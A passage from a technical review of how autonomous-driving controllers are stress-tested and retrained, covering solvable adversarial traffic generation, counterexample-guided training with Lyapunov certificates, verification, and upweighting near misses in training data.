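where $h$ is $-1$ if every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance, and positive if one is closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of the drive, and the minimum assumes the policy that handles it best. If $V^*(s)$ is zero or less, some policy can keep its distance from then on. The states for which this holds form the largest feasible region. The attacker trains to endanger the tested car only while the car is inside the region and will still be inside it at the next step. Otherwise it trains to let the car back in.

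Nobody can try every policy, so the team estimated $V^*$ from drives recorded with several controllers. They acknowledge that the estimated region changes with the training settings, mainly because they had too little data. The region is also stricter than avoiding a collision requires, because $h$ turns positive at the set distance rather than at contact. A car outside the region may be unable to keep that distance but still able to avoid a collision easily.

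Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, object that this boundary depends on the controller. The objection is only partly fair, because the boundary is defined by the best policy, although an estimate from recorded drives can hardly account for manoeuvres that none of the recorded controllers attempted. They replace this estimate with a physics calculation. At every moment, their score compares the gap to the attacking car with the distance that maximum braking would need, and allows for how far the tested car could move sideways in the time left. A negative score means that no braking or steering can prevent the crash.

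A second model learns to predict how close the tested controller is to crashing, and the attacker tries to raise this predicted risk. Whenever the physical score is below a set threshold, or will be at the next step, the attacker trains to restore the score instead. This is meant to find scenes where a car could avoid a crash but the tested controller fails to. Averaged over three controllers, these attacks caused collisions in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the strongest earlier generator.

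A calculation based only on physics can count too many crashes as escapable, because it assumes that the car reacts instantly. A car travelling at 15 metres a second can stop for an obstacle 20 metres away, since braking takes 17.3 metres. If its controller needs half a second to react, the car travels another 7.5 metres before braking and hits the obstacle. The three controllers in the main test had a more serious limitation, because each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether there was a vehicle in front. These inputs don't include a car approaching from the side at a junction, so perhaps no controller that relied on them could have avoided some of the crashes that were physically escapable.

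To test whether a scenario is solvable, Mei and colleagues' system, AlignADV, has a rule-based expert drive the tested car through it. A model first proposes 32 paths for another vehicle in each recorded scene, and the expert then drives against each one. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route, so the expert can't pass by stopping at the start and waiting.

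The team then pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene and applies direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models, to make the solvable path in each pair more probable. If the expert fails on all 32 paths, the team favours those on which the expert got further. This cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average minimum time to collision (TTC) stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the scenes were about as dangerous as before.

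A scene counts as "solvable" here if this expert can survive it. The expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will be in the next moments, which no real controller does, so it may survive scenes that depend on foresight. But it steers only to follow the lane, and it responds to danger only by braking, or by speeding up if a car is closing in from behind. If swerving is the only way out, the scene counts as unsolvable, although a good driver might escape. The experts in the earlier work also had privileged information, so their labels are probably too generous for the same reason. Mei and colleagues suggest using several more capable experts in future.

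### What removing the impossible scenes achieved

Mei and colleagues compared controllers trained on recorded traffic, on unrestricted attacks made with Zhang and Li's method, and on attacks from the adjusted generator. All three were trained on randomly chosen scenes, which separates the generator's effect from that of AlignADV's own scheme for choosing scenes. The table gives crash rates on 98 held-out scenes, with the spread across training runs with different random seeds.

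| Trained on | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| Unrestricted attacks | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
| Solvable attacks | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |

Training on attacks of either kind clearly helped in adversarial traffic. The benefit of making the attacks solvable is much less certain. In normal traffic it is 1.16 percentage points, or about one scene in 98, and the ranges overlap. If each figure averages five training runs, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. On the same assumption, the 2.5-point difference in adversarial traffic would be a little over twice its standard error. Every run also used the same 98 scenes, so the spread across seeds doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on a different 98.

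Controllers trained on solvable attacks also completed more of the route in normal traffic, 77.8% compared with 75.7% after unrestricted attacks. They needed 27% fewer training steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. In adversarial traffic, they needed only 6% fewer steps to reach the corresponding threshold.

About 96% of the proposed paths were solvable before the adjustment, so a large effect would have been surprising. That figure seems to cover every path the model proposed, since the counts match 32 paths in each of 480 scenes. But training used the path most likely to cause a collision, and a larger share of those was presumably unsolvable.

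Ruan and colleagues report a bigger improvement, but they tested only on attacked scenes, so their results don't measure the effect on ordinary driving. Their controller collided in 85.4% of the attacked scenes before further training, in 13.4% after training on scenes from the strongest earlier generator, and in 7.2% after training on scenes from their own generator. With an obstacle on a straight road, however, the collision rate was 5% after training on the earlier generator's scenes and 20% after training on theirs.

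### Whether the attacks look like traffic

A solvable scene can still be unrealistic. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with an attacker that steered a single car directly, without a traffic model. STRIVE's attacking cars accelerated half as hard on average and left the road in fewer scenes (10.8% against 16.5%). More of its scenes were also solvable (83.5% against 73.4%), so realism and solvability improved together in this comparison.

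The traffic model constrained the attacking car least. The recorded traffic contained no collisions, so the model treated any path toward one as improbable, and it was hard to make the attacking car cause a crash under the full penalty for improbable paths. The team therefore relaxed the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the tested car. In separate work, Chen and colleagues report that their attackers tend to break traffic law.

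*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* treats realism as a matter of degree. Its ideal attacker reweights ordinary traffic according to how badly the controller does:

$$P_{\text{attack}}(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\; e^{-J(\pi_\theta,\, y)/\tau}$$

where $y$ is what the other vehicles do, $J$ is the controller's total reward and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how far the attacker may depart from ordinary traffic. Suppose that 1% of drivers cut in dangerously and that a cut-in costs the controller 100 points of reward. At a temperature of 20, cut-ins make up 60% of the attacks. At 10, they make up more than 99%. Because $J$ covers the whole reward, this attacker also gains when the controller leaves the road or makes little progress, and an attacker that looks only for collisions would miss those failures.

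A scenario that resembles ordinary traffic may still give the controller no way to avoid a crash. For example, a driver looking at a phone could realistically run into the back of a stopped car, and the stopped car could do little to prevent it. Scenario builders therefore need to check separately whether a scene could happen and whether the controller could avoid a crash in it.

### A collision rate under attack

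Chen and colleagues tested one driving program at the same simulated junctions while varying the surrounding traffic. The program was an expert that normally supplies training examples for other controllers.

| Other vehicles | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated traffic | 0% |
| Attacker limited by the feasible region | 5% |
| Attacker with a fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11% |
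| Attacker with no limit | 37.5% |
| Attacker of Hanselmann and colleagues | 77% |

Every row tests the same driving program, so these figures measure the attackers at least as much as the driving. None of them estimates how often the program would crash on a road.

The failure rate also depends on how long the attacker searches. Suppose a controller fails in one of every 1,000 variations of a scene. An attacker that tries 32 random variations finds a failure in 3% of scenes. It finds one in 63% of scenes with 1,000 tries and in more than 99% with 5,000, although neither the controller nor the traffic is more dangerous. Most of these generators also don't record how common each scene would be in real traffic, so engineers cannot correct the rate with importance weights.

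Scenes designed to make one controller crash may not make another crash. Hanselmann and colleagues made their overhead-map planner crash in more than 80% of scenes when they attacked it directly. Ruan and colleagues used the same method to generate 100 left-turn scenes against a different driving program, then replayed them on the overhead-map planner, which never crashed. Scenes from their own method transferred better, but the collision rate still ranged from 11% to 88% across seven controllers. A team that has trained a controller on attacks therefore needs to generate new attacks against the retrained version, because it may pass the old scenes only by taking a different path.

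## Counterexample-guided training

A team that attacks its controller, retrains it on the crashes and then attacks the new version is running a loop. Counterexample-guided training is the general form of that loop:

1. State a requirement for the controller.
2. Search for a counterexample, a concrete state or episode that violates the requirement.
3. Add the counterexample to the training data.
4. Retrain the controller and search again.

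Counterexample-guided training comes from program synthesis, in which software writes a program to meet a specification and a checker looks for counterexamples, or inputs that make the program violate it. Adversarial traffic is one way to search for counterexamples. For small controllers, some methods can check every state in a region, so finding no counterexample proves that none exists there.

### Falsification

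Falsification is a search for a run that violates a requirement. An optimiser changes the conditions of the run to lower its robustness value, the signed margin by which it meets the requirement, until that value is negative.

Suppose the requirement for the left turn is that the turning car leaves the crossing point before the oncoming car arrives, and the optimiser can vary the oncoming car's acceleration. At 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s², the margin is 0.50, 0.26, 0.07 and −0.08 seconds, respectively. As in the cross-entropy method, the optimiser can use the near misses to determine that it should increase the acceleration, whereas a record of crashes alone would score the first three runs the same.

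Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, trained an attacking car to hit a tested car on a simulated two-lane highway. When rewarded only for collisions, the attacker learned quickly if it always started behind and to the left of the tested car, but much more slowly if it could start from any of eight positions. Adding a reward based on time to collision (TTC) fixed the slowdown. The attacker then caused a crash in 97% of runs against a rule-based driver and 90% against a learned one.

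A falsifier that finds no counterexamples has not proved that none exist. It may have stopped too early, or the margin may give no warning of the failure, as with a missed detection.

### A certificate and its counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, made the search exhaustive for controllers that bring a system to rest at a target, for example by balancing a pendulum upright. They trained each controller together with a certificate, a second function whose properties prove that the controller works. The certificate is a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like a measure of energy:

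$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad \nabla V(x)\cdot f_u(x) < 0 \qquad \text{for } x \neq 0$$

Here $x$ is the state measured from the target, and $f_u(x)$ is how fast the state changes under the controller $u$. The last expression is therefore the rate at which $V$ changes, and it must be negative. Suppose these conditions hold in some area, and the set of states with $V(x) \le c$, called the certified region, lies wholly inside that area. Then a system that starts in the certified region never leaves it and settles at the target.

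The learner is a program that adjusts the controller and a neural network for $V$ by gradient descent. It minimises the violations at $N$ sampled states:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max(0, -V(x_i)) + \max\big(0, \nabla V(x_i)\cdot f_u(x_i)\big)\Big) + V(0)^2$$

The solver dReal then searches the whole area, except a tiny ball around the target, for a state where $V$ is not positive or not falling. Any state it finds joins the samples, and training resumes. The loop ends when the solver shows that no such state is left.

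For example, suppose a system has one state variable, $x$, which drifts away from the target at a speed of $x^3$ while the controller pushes it back at a speed of $kx$. With $V = x^2$, the rate of change of $V$ is $2x^2(x^2 - k)$, which is negative only while $x^2$ is less than $k$. The builders want a guarantee for every $x$ between −2 and 2.

| Controller's gain $k$ | $V$ falls out to $x$ = | Counterexample found | Rate of change of $V$ there |
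|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | +5.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.80 | +4.8 |
| 3.5 | 1.87 | 1.95 | +2.3 |
| 4.1 | 2.02 | none | |

In the last row, $x^2$ is at most 4 and $k$ is 4.1, so $V$ falls everywhere in the range except at the target. Successful test runs could not prove this, however many there were.

The solver works to a small tolerance, so it sometimes returns a state that only nearly violates the conditions. Chang and colleagues keep these near-violations as extra samples, which cannot harm the proof. But they don't help much either, because the formula above gives them a loss of zero until a later update turns them into real violations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a loss that can include a margin $\delta$:

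$$\max\big(0,\ V(x_{\text{next}}) - V(x) + \delta\big)$$

With $\delta$ above zero, a state where $V$ barely falls still has a loss, so training keeps pushing it away from the limit.

Chang and colleagues report certified regions 300 to 600% larger than those of a standard linear design. They tested four problems and slightly relaxed the conditions in two of them to avoid numerical problems in the solver. More seriously, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the released code for a vehicle following a circular path forces the steering to zero at the target. A vehicle has to keep steering to stay on a circle, so the target was not a resting state and the guarantee did not hold. The theorem assumes that the target is a resting state, and the solver skips the states right around it, which is presumably why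 no counterexample exposed the mistake.

### Samples on both sides of the edge

When $k$ is 2.5 in the example, the edge of the certified region is at 1.58. A safe sample at 1.50 and a violation at 1.65 locate it to within 0.15. Samples at 0.3 and 5 are also on opposite sides of the edge, but they locate it only to within 4.7.

Before the counterexample loop, Li, Zhong and colleagues sample training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. They argue that outside samples alone can make the region collapse onto the target, and that inside samples alone do nothing to make it grow. Random sampling may draw too few states from inside, because the region can be tiny. For a cart balancing a pole, it filled less than 1% of the training area. The method gets inside samples by moving states toward the region. Nothing pushes them further once they cross the edge, so many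 probably end up just inside it.

The team trained the cart-pole controller in four ways and applied three checks. The table gives the share of training runs that passed each check.

| Training | Formal proof | No violation found by a strong search | Simulated runs reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with random samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
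| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When used alone, the counterexample loop failed because violations accumulated faster than training could remove them. After the sampling stage, the controller already worked in simulation, and the loop only had to fix the states where the certificate still failed. Counterexamples seem to work well for repairing a controller that nearly works but poorly for building one from scratch. Chang and colleagues also started from a working linear controller.

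Even then, small violations remained near the edges of the region. The verifier (the program that attempts the proof) shrinks the region just enough to exclude each one, rather than sending it back for training, and keeps everything it has already proved about the rest. The counterexamples therefore determine where the certified region ends. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) finds the edge by trying regions of different sizes. It runs a fast search first, and if that finds a counterexample, it rejects that size without running the slow verifier.

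Training on too few counterexamples at a time can also cause problems. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a learner given only one or two may overfit to them, so that each new search finds another state close by. The remedy is to add neighbouring points to each counterexample, whether or not those points violate the Lyapunov conditions.

### What verifiers can now prove

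*PolarNet* (2026) distinguishes methods that find counterexamples with an exact solver from those that use gradients, which are faster but can miss violations. Researchers now commonly search with gradients during training and leave the proof until after training.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does the proof. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over a whole box of states. If the bound is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the computation on each part. It processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

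To prove that $x^2 - x + 0.5$ is positive between 0 and 1, a crude version of the method combines the smallest possible $x^2$ with the largest possible $x$. This gives a lower bound of $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, which is inconclusive. Between 0 and 0.25, the same calculation gives $0 - 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25$, which proves the claim for that piece. Five pieces cover the whole range, and the smallest ones lie next to 0.5, where the expression is closest to zero. Near-violations therefore take a verifier more computation, because it has to divide the space around them into small pieces.

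On one benchmark with two state variables, this approach took 4 seconds and dReal took 11 hours. The cart-pole, with four variables, still took 21 hours. For a six-variable drone, Li, Zhong and colleagues proved only that it would not leave a certain region. For a twelve-variable drone they proved nothing, and a long enough search often still found violations of the certificate's conditions. Such a violation is a fault in the controller and certificate taken together, and sometimes the certificate is at fault rather than the controller. However, more than a million simulated flights all reached the target, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below about three in a million for starting states drawn the same way.

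*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still calls verification the main challenge in counterexample-guided training. It contributes a tighter bound, which lets the verifier discard more of the space at each step.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli ran the full loop on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, retraining until the verifier accepted the certificate or 15 minutes ran out. They tried six kinds of certificate five times on each system, and 59 of the 60 runs succeeded. On the pendulum, an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds of verification on average, while one whose structure guarantees that $V$ is positive and bowl-like needed only one, so a well-chosen design can greatly reduce the number of counterexamples needed. The verifier then checked outward ring by ring until one failed, which enlarged that design's certified region about sixfold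 without retraining.

These controllers have 177 parameters and take two numbers as input. A network that drives from camera images has millions of parameters or more, and nobody can write a formula for the images its camera will produce.

### Counterexamples in pictures

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) applied the loop, without a proof, to a network that detects cars. Their software made pictures by pasting cars onto photographs of roads, so the correct answer for each picture was known. The network had about 98% precision and recall on random pictures of this kind. They counted a picture as a counterexample if the network's precision or recall on it fell below 75%.

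Adding 750 counterexamples to the 1,500 original training pictures raised precision on new counterexamples by 14 to 16 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points from cropping, flipping and blurring the old pictures. The comparison lacks an obvious control: adding 750 new pictures that the network already got right, perhaps by a small margin. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the pictures being counterexamples and how much from their being new.

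The team recorded the car models, background and brightness of each failure, then searched where failures clustered. This search found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random search. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen this way worked about as well as retraining on 750 random counterexamples. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that includes the same kind of loop, offers some samplers that find varied counterexamples and others that quickly find similar ones.

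Generating the first batch of counterexamples took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. The team gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours and treated the growing difficulty as informal assurance. But the third round of training also lowered precision on the first batch, from 86% before the round to between 71% and 84% in the four versions it produced, even though the earlier counterexamples were still in the training data.

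### The taxiing aircraft

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for failures of the whole system rather than errors in perception, since an error such as missing a car in a picture may never lead to a crash. In a flight simulator, a small aircraft taxis along a runway using a camera on its right wing. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. The system fails if the aircraft leaves the runway.

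Reachability analysis computes which starting states end in failure. Let $l(x)$ be the signed distance to the edge of the runway, positive when the aircraft is on it. The value of a starting state is the smallest such distance over the next ten seconds:

$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 10} l(x_\tau)$$

The robustness value of "always stay on the runway" is zero or less for failing states and slightly positive for near misses. The team trained a second network to approximate this value, using about a million sampled states. This took 15 hours, while they estimated that simulating a million runs would have taken 70 days. Because the values are approximate, the resulting map shows where failures are likely but does not prove anything about them.

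The map showed that in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. At night the marking was too dark to see, and from the same starting point the aircraft stayed on the runway. The size of the network's error poorly predicted the danger, because the steering recovered from some large errors while some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway.

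To repair the controller, the team took images from the failing states, labelled them with the aircraft's true position and added them to the original training data. They had to repeat the failure images to give them enough weight, while including enough safe images that the network didn't lose what it had already learned. One round of retraining shrank the set of failing states by 20%. At another airport, where none of the new images came from, the average estimation error fell by 10%, but the aircraft now failed from some starting states that it had previously handled, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

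A detector trained to recognise images that lead to failure made mistakes that clustered at the boundary of the failing set, where two nearly identical images could have opposite labels. Near misses are the hardest cases to label, and an approximate $V$ is also most likely to have the wrong sign near that boundary.

### Forgetting old opponents

CRASH shows how severe forgetting can be. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an attacker, retrained the tested car against it, then trained a new attacker against the retrained car, continuing for five cycles in total. When each side trained only against its latest opponent, the final car crashed in 20% of runs against the newest attacker but in 58 to 62% against the four older ones. Its average crash rate across all five attackers was 52%, hardly better than the original car's 60%.

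Keeping every old attacker and drawing one at random for each run worked better, reducing the average crash rate from 64% to 38%. Most of that drop came in the first cycle, which brought the rate to 43%. In later cycles it fluctuated between 33% and 45%. Favouring the strongest attackers didn't help (56% before, 58% after). Since the final car had trained against all five attackers used in the test, its crash rate against a new one may be higher than 38%. These rates include every collision, whoever was at fault.

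### Violations or near misses

When there is time to fix only a few things, violations should come before near misses. A counterexample proves that the requirement fails in a particular case, but a near miss can occur even when the controller is handling the situation correctly.

What a controller can learn from a near miss or a failure depends on how it is trained. The Lyapunov learner needs only the state, since it can improve by reducing its loss there. The taxiing network needs the aircraft's true position, which the simulator can supply even when the aircraft is about to leave the runway. Imitation learning needs a good action to copy, and a recording of a crash doesn't include one unless an expert adds it afterwards.

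A near miss contains a recovery only if the controller did something to prevent the failure. The turning car did the same thing in all four of the falsifier's left-turn runs, so none of them contains a recovery. A falsifier produces many near misses while searching for each violation, so somebody has to check which of them contain a recovery.

Near misses can also be used inside the loop to check retraining. If an update lowers the gain in the one-variable example from 4.1 to 3.9, $V$ still falls fast at $x = 1$, but it now rises at $x = 2$, where it was only just falling before. The damage therefore shows up first at the near-violation. Near misses also remain available when counterexamples run short, as happened to Dreossi and colleagues.

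None of these studies compared a controller trained on violations with one trained on near misses. The support for using both comes mostly from work on certificates, where samples on both sides of a boundary help locate it. It is an open question whether the same mix helps a driving controller.

### When the loop stops

The loop ends with a guarantee only if the last search was exhaustive and found no counterexample. The guarantee covers the stated requirement, within the region the verifier checked, for the equations that describe the system. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's guarantee excludes a small neighbourhood of the target, so they can't claim that the pendulum comes to rest exactly upright. If the real pendulum is heavier than the one in the equations, the proof may not apply to it.

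A verifier can also return "unknown", meaning it neither proved the requirement nor found a violation. With more time or tighter bounds, it might do either.

Nobody has proved that the counterexample-guided loop must end when the model is a neural network. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that it must end for some simpler models but need not end in a general setting. The loop can't succeed if no controller can meet the requirement. For example, if the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum from some starting angle, the search will keep finding counterexamples.

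Most teams therefore stop at a limit they choose. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends when fewer than 1% of the tested states are violations and the store of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds. Dreossi and colleagues stopped when they were unwilling to continue, Kulkarni and colleagues after five cycles, and Chakraborty and colleagues after one. A team that stops this way should publish its search method and how long it ran, because a different optimiser might find a violation in minutes.

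## Training more often on close calls

If near misses make up 1% of a controller's training data, a random batch of 100 examples contains one on average, and 37% of batches contain none. A team can find more near misses by attacking the controller or searching for counterexamples, but it can also upweight the ones it already has. Upweighting is easy to set up, but it is hard to choose which examples get extra weight and how much, because the weights also affect how the controller drives in ordinary traffic.

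### Sampling, loss weights and curricula

If each example $i$ has a weight $w_i$, the imitation objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Builders can multiply each example's loss by its weight, or they can leave the loss alone and draw examples with probability proportional to their weights. If near misses are a share $p$ of the data and each has weight $w$, while every other example has weight 1, their share of the training becomes

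$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

A tenfold weight therefore raises near misses from 1% to 9.2%.

Loss weights and weighted sampling move the parameters in the same direction on average, but loss weights make training noisier. With loss weights, a batch of 100 examples contains about one near miss, which counts as much as ten ordinary examples, so each update depends heavily on which near miss the batch includes. With weighted sampling, a batch contains about nine near misses, and only one batch in 15,000 has none. The variance that near misses add to each update is about nine times smaller than with loss weights.

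Neither method adds information. If a million recorded moments include 10,000 near misses, a million weighted draws will use each of them about nine times, and a large network may memorise them. Loss weights can also stop having an effect when a network fits all the data almost exactly, because multiplying a near-zero loss by ten still gives a near-zero loss.

A curriculum changes the sampling weights during training. It might begin with wide gaps in traffic and add narrower ones as the controller improves. *How to train a self-driving vehicle* (2023) tested this on lane keeping and pedestrian avoidance. A curriculum improved on plain reinforcement learning, but replaying stored experience made the results worse in most of the combinations tried. The curriculum also needed a sensible ranking of difficulty. The researchers could use road curvature for lane keeping, but most traffic situations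 have no such obvious scale.

One way to rank scenes is by how often the current controller fails in them. A scene that always ends the same way gives reinforcement learning little to compare. If the controller has a 1% chance of failing in a scene, eight tries will all end the same way 92% of the time. If the chance is 50%, this happens less than 1% of the time. Scenes where the controller sometimes crashes and sometimes narrowly escapes therefore provide the most comparisons. Which scenes these are changes as the controller improves, so the builders have to keep updating their choice.

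Mei and colleagues compared several ways of choosing scenes for AlignADV, their system for generating solvable attacks. AlignADV's own sampler gave a crash rate of 11.80%, compared with 14.70% for a static sampler and 14.85% for one based on past results. The last two rates are about the same as the 14.79% the team got in normal traffic by choosing solvable attacks at random. AlignADV's advantage of 2.9 percentage points over the static sampler is about three scenes in a test set of 98. If these training runs varied as much as the team's others, the difference is a little over twice the standard error, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

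### Why the edge needs more examples

Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* that, near the boundary between safety and failure, a small change in the situation can reverse which action is right. They used imitation to train a separate controller for each driving style, then used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch between controllers.

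A single controller can fail on the left turn. The turning car needs three and a half seconds to get clear, so its driver should go if the oncoming car is four seconds away and wait if it is three seconds away. A network trained on few examples between those two may blend the answers and pull out at half the normal acceleration. Starting from rest, the car then takes almost five seconds to get clear, so it crashes if the oncoming car is four seconds away. Either waiting or going at normal acceleration would have been safe. Extra weight on examples near the switch between waiting and going increases the training penalty for this blending, which pushes the network to learn a sharp change.

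Ordinary data contain few close calls because good drivers usually leave more room. How much weighting can help depends on how rare these examples are. Liu and Feng write that rebalancing methods usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one between common and rare classes. In safety-critical perception, the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

To raise a one-in-a-million event to 10% of training, each example would need a weight of about 111,000. A data set of a billion moments would contain only 1,000 such events, and a billion weighted draws would use each one 100,000 times. The controller would mostly learn the details of those 1,000 recordings, so builders also need new examples from the road or a simulator.

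### Which moments deserve the weight

Giving examples extra weight because they ended in near misses can make a controller take more risks than the drivers it learned from. Suppose one in five recorded drivers takes a four-second gap in traffic and gets across with half a second to spare, while the other four wait. Only the first driver produces a near miss. If the builders weight near misses tenfold, driving into the gap goes from 20% of the training weight in this situation to 71%. A controller that copies its data in those proportions will take most four-second gaps, even though most of the drivers waited.

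In reinforcement learning, overweighting near misses can also make an action look safer than it is. Suppose entering a narrower gap causes a crash 20% of the time and a near miss the other 80%. If training weights near misses tenfold and leaves the weight on crashes unchanged, the apparent crash rate falls to 2.4%.

A better rule is to give the same extra weight to every example in which the driver faced the narrow gap, whether the driver crashed, nearly crashed or waited. The failure probability of a state can help flag these situations before the outcome is known. But if the builders compute it only for the controller's own choice, it will miss the situations that the controller has learned to avoid.

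In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) gave extra weight to situations that a model predicted would be difficult. The model learned to score difficulty from the driving of an autonomous fleet, and the team used its scores to choose training scenes for a different planner, which learned by imitation. A planner trained on 10% of the data did as well as one trained on all of it, which means much of the ordinary driving was redundant. When the team favoured difficult scenes and still used only 10% of the data, the planner had 15% fewer collisions and followed its route 14% better than one trained on all the data.

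In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared six weighting schemes for offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded drives. The schemes were based on hand-written rules for danger, the model's uncertainty, or unusual behaviour by the recorded driver. All of them beat uniform sampling. Weighting by uncertainty did best, reducing the collision rate in simulation from 16.0% to 5.5%. Because a model can be uncertain when there is no danger, this result is stronger evidence for selective training in general than for training on near misses.

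The study also found that weighting individual moments worked better for quick reactions, while weighting whole scenarios worked better for planning ahead. The left turn suggests a possible reason. Clearance is lowest when the car is already crossing and the driver can do little except keep going. The decision that caused the danger came three seconds earlier, when the car was standing still and nothing was close to it. Builders who weight only the closest moments give that decision no extra weight.

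### Dense learning

When developers fix one fault in a controller by training on variations of it, another side of the same problem, or a new problem, may appear later. Henry Liu, who led the Michigan work on near misses, calls this the "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's account of the project. Developers can respond by designing a new network or by changing the training data. A new design takes too much time and money, so their instinct is to add more crashes to the data.

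Feng, Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a controller on a different mix, using both crashes and near misses, in *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). They generated these situations in simulation and prioritized them over routine driving. The work builds on the test traffic in which Feng and colleagues trained attacking vehicles only on critical moments, but it trains the tested car instead.

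Data from crashes alone lacks examples of what to do, and it can also mislead a controller about what to avoid. Suppose 1,000 simulated runs reach the same dangerous moment. The controller brakes in 900 of them, and 20% of those end in a crash. It carries on in the other 100, and 60% of those end in a crash.

| Action | Runs | Crashes | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Carry on | 100 | 60 | 40 |

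Three-quarters of the crashes followed braking because the controller usually brakes. If the builders trained it to avoid whatever it did before a crash, they would discourage the safer action three times as often as the more dangerous one. Including the near misses shows that braking is safer, since 80% of the runs with braking ended safely, compared with only 40% of the others.

Many reinforcement-learning methods correct for how often the controller chooses each action, so they can work out which way to adjust the controller from crashes alone, but including near misses reduces the noise. In this example, a basic method that scores every outcome against the average needs nearly 40% fewer runs than one that uses only the crashes. This saving is useful but much smaller than the gain from ignoring millions of uneventful moments.

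University of Michigan Engineering reports that "safety performance" improved by 90% at the university's Mcity test track, or "up to 90%" in one place, but does not define the term. The figure could refer to crashes, to crashes and near misses together, or to some other score. If it means 90% fewer crashes, its importance depends on the crash rate before the improvement. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles in Liu and colleagues' simulated test, so a 90% cut would leave about 3 crashes per 10,000 miles, still about 100 times the human average.

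With few tests, the measured improvement is also imprecise. Suppose a car crashed in 20 of 100 staged tests before training and in 2 of 100 afterwards. That is a 90% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval for the second crash rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. Even if the original 20% were exact, the true reduction could be from 65% to 99%.

A large improvement also doesn't show how much the near misses contributed. Liu says that training works better with both kinds of event than with crashes alone, but the university's account has no separate figures for the two. The clearest evidence would come from training three copies of the same controller, one on ordinary driving, one on crashes alone and one on crashes with near misses, then running the same tests on all three.

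Even that comparison would not separate the effect of using near misses from the effect of having more examples. At the team's ratio of a thousand near misses to each crash, 100 crashes would come with 100,000 near misses. A controller trained on both would have about a thousand times as many critical examples and might do better for that reason alone. A fourth controller, trained on 50 crashes and 50 near misses, would show whether a near miss is as useful for training as a crash. For a builder on a budget, the larger comparison matters more, since near misses are useful partly because they are cheap. The team's code has been public since July 2024 as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"*, which should make such comparisons easier for others.

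Because near misses outnumber crashes a thousand to one, the builders must also choose how to weight the two within the critical set. If they weight every event equally, crashes make up only 0.1% of the set. If they give crashes and near misses equal total weight, each crash counts a thousand times as much as a near miss, and dangerous situations appear to end in a crash half the time. Unless the training method corrects for this, the controller may learn to avoid situations that it could nearly always handle.

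### Needless braking

Return to the data in which near misses are 1% of moments, and suppose expert drivers brake in 90% of those and in 5% of all others. If a controller cannot tell the two kinds of moment apart, the best it can do by imitation is to brake at the average rate:

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 5.9\%$$

With a tenfold weight on near misses, the average becomes

$$0.092 \times 0.90 + 0.908 \times 0.05 = 12.8\%$$

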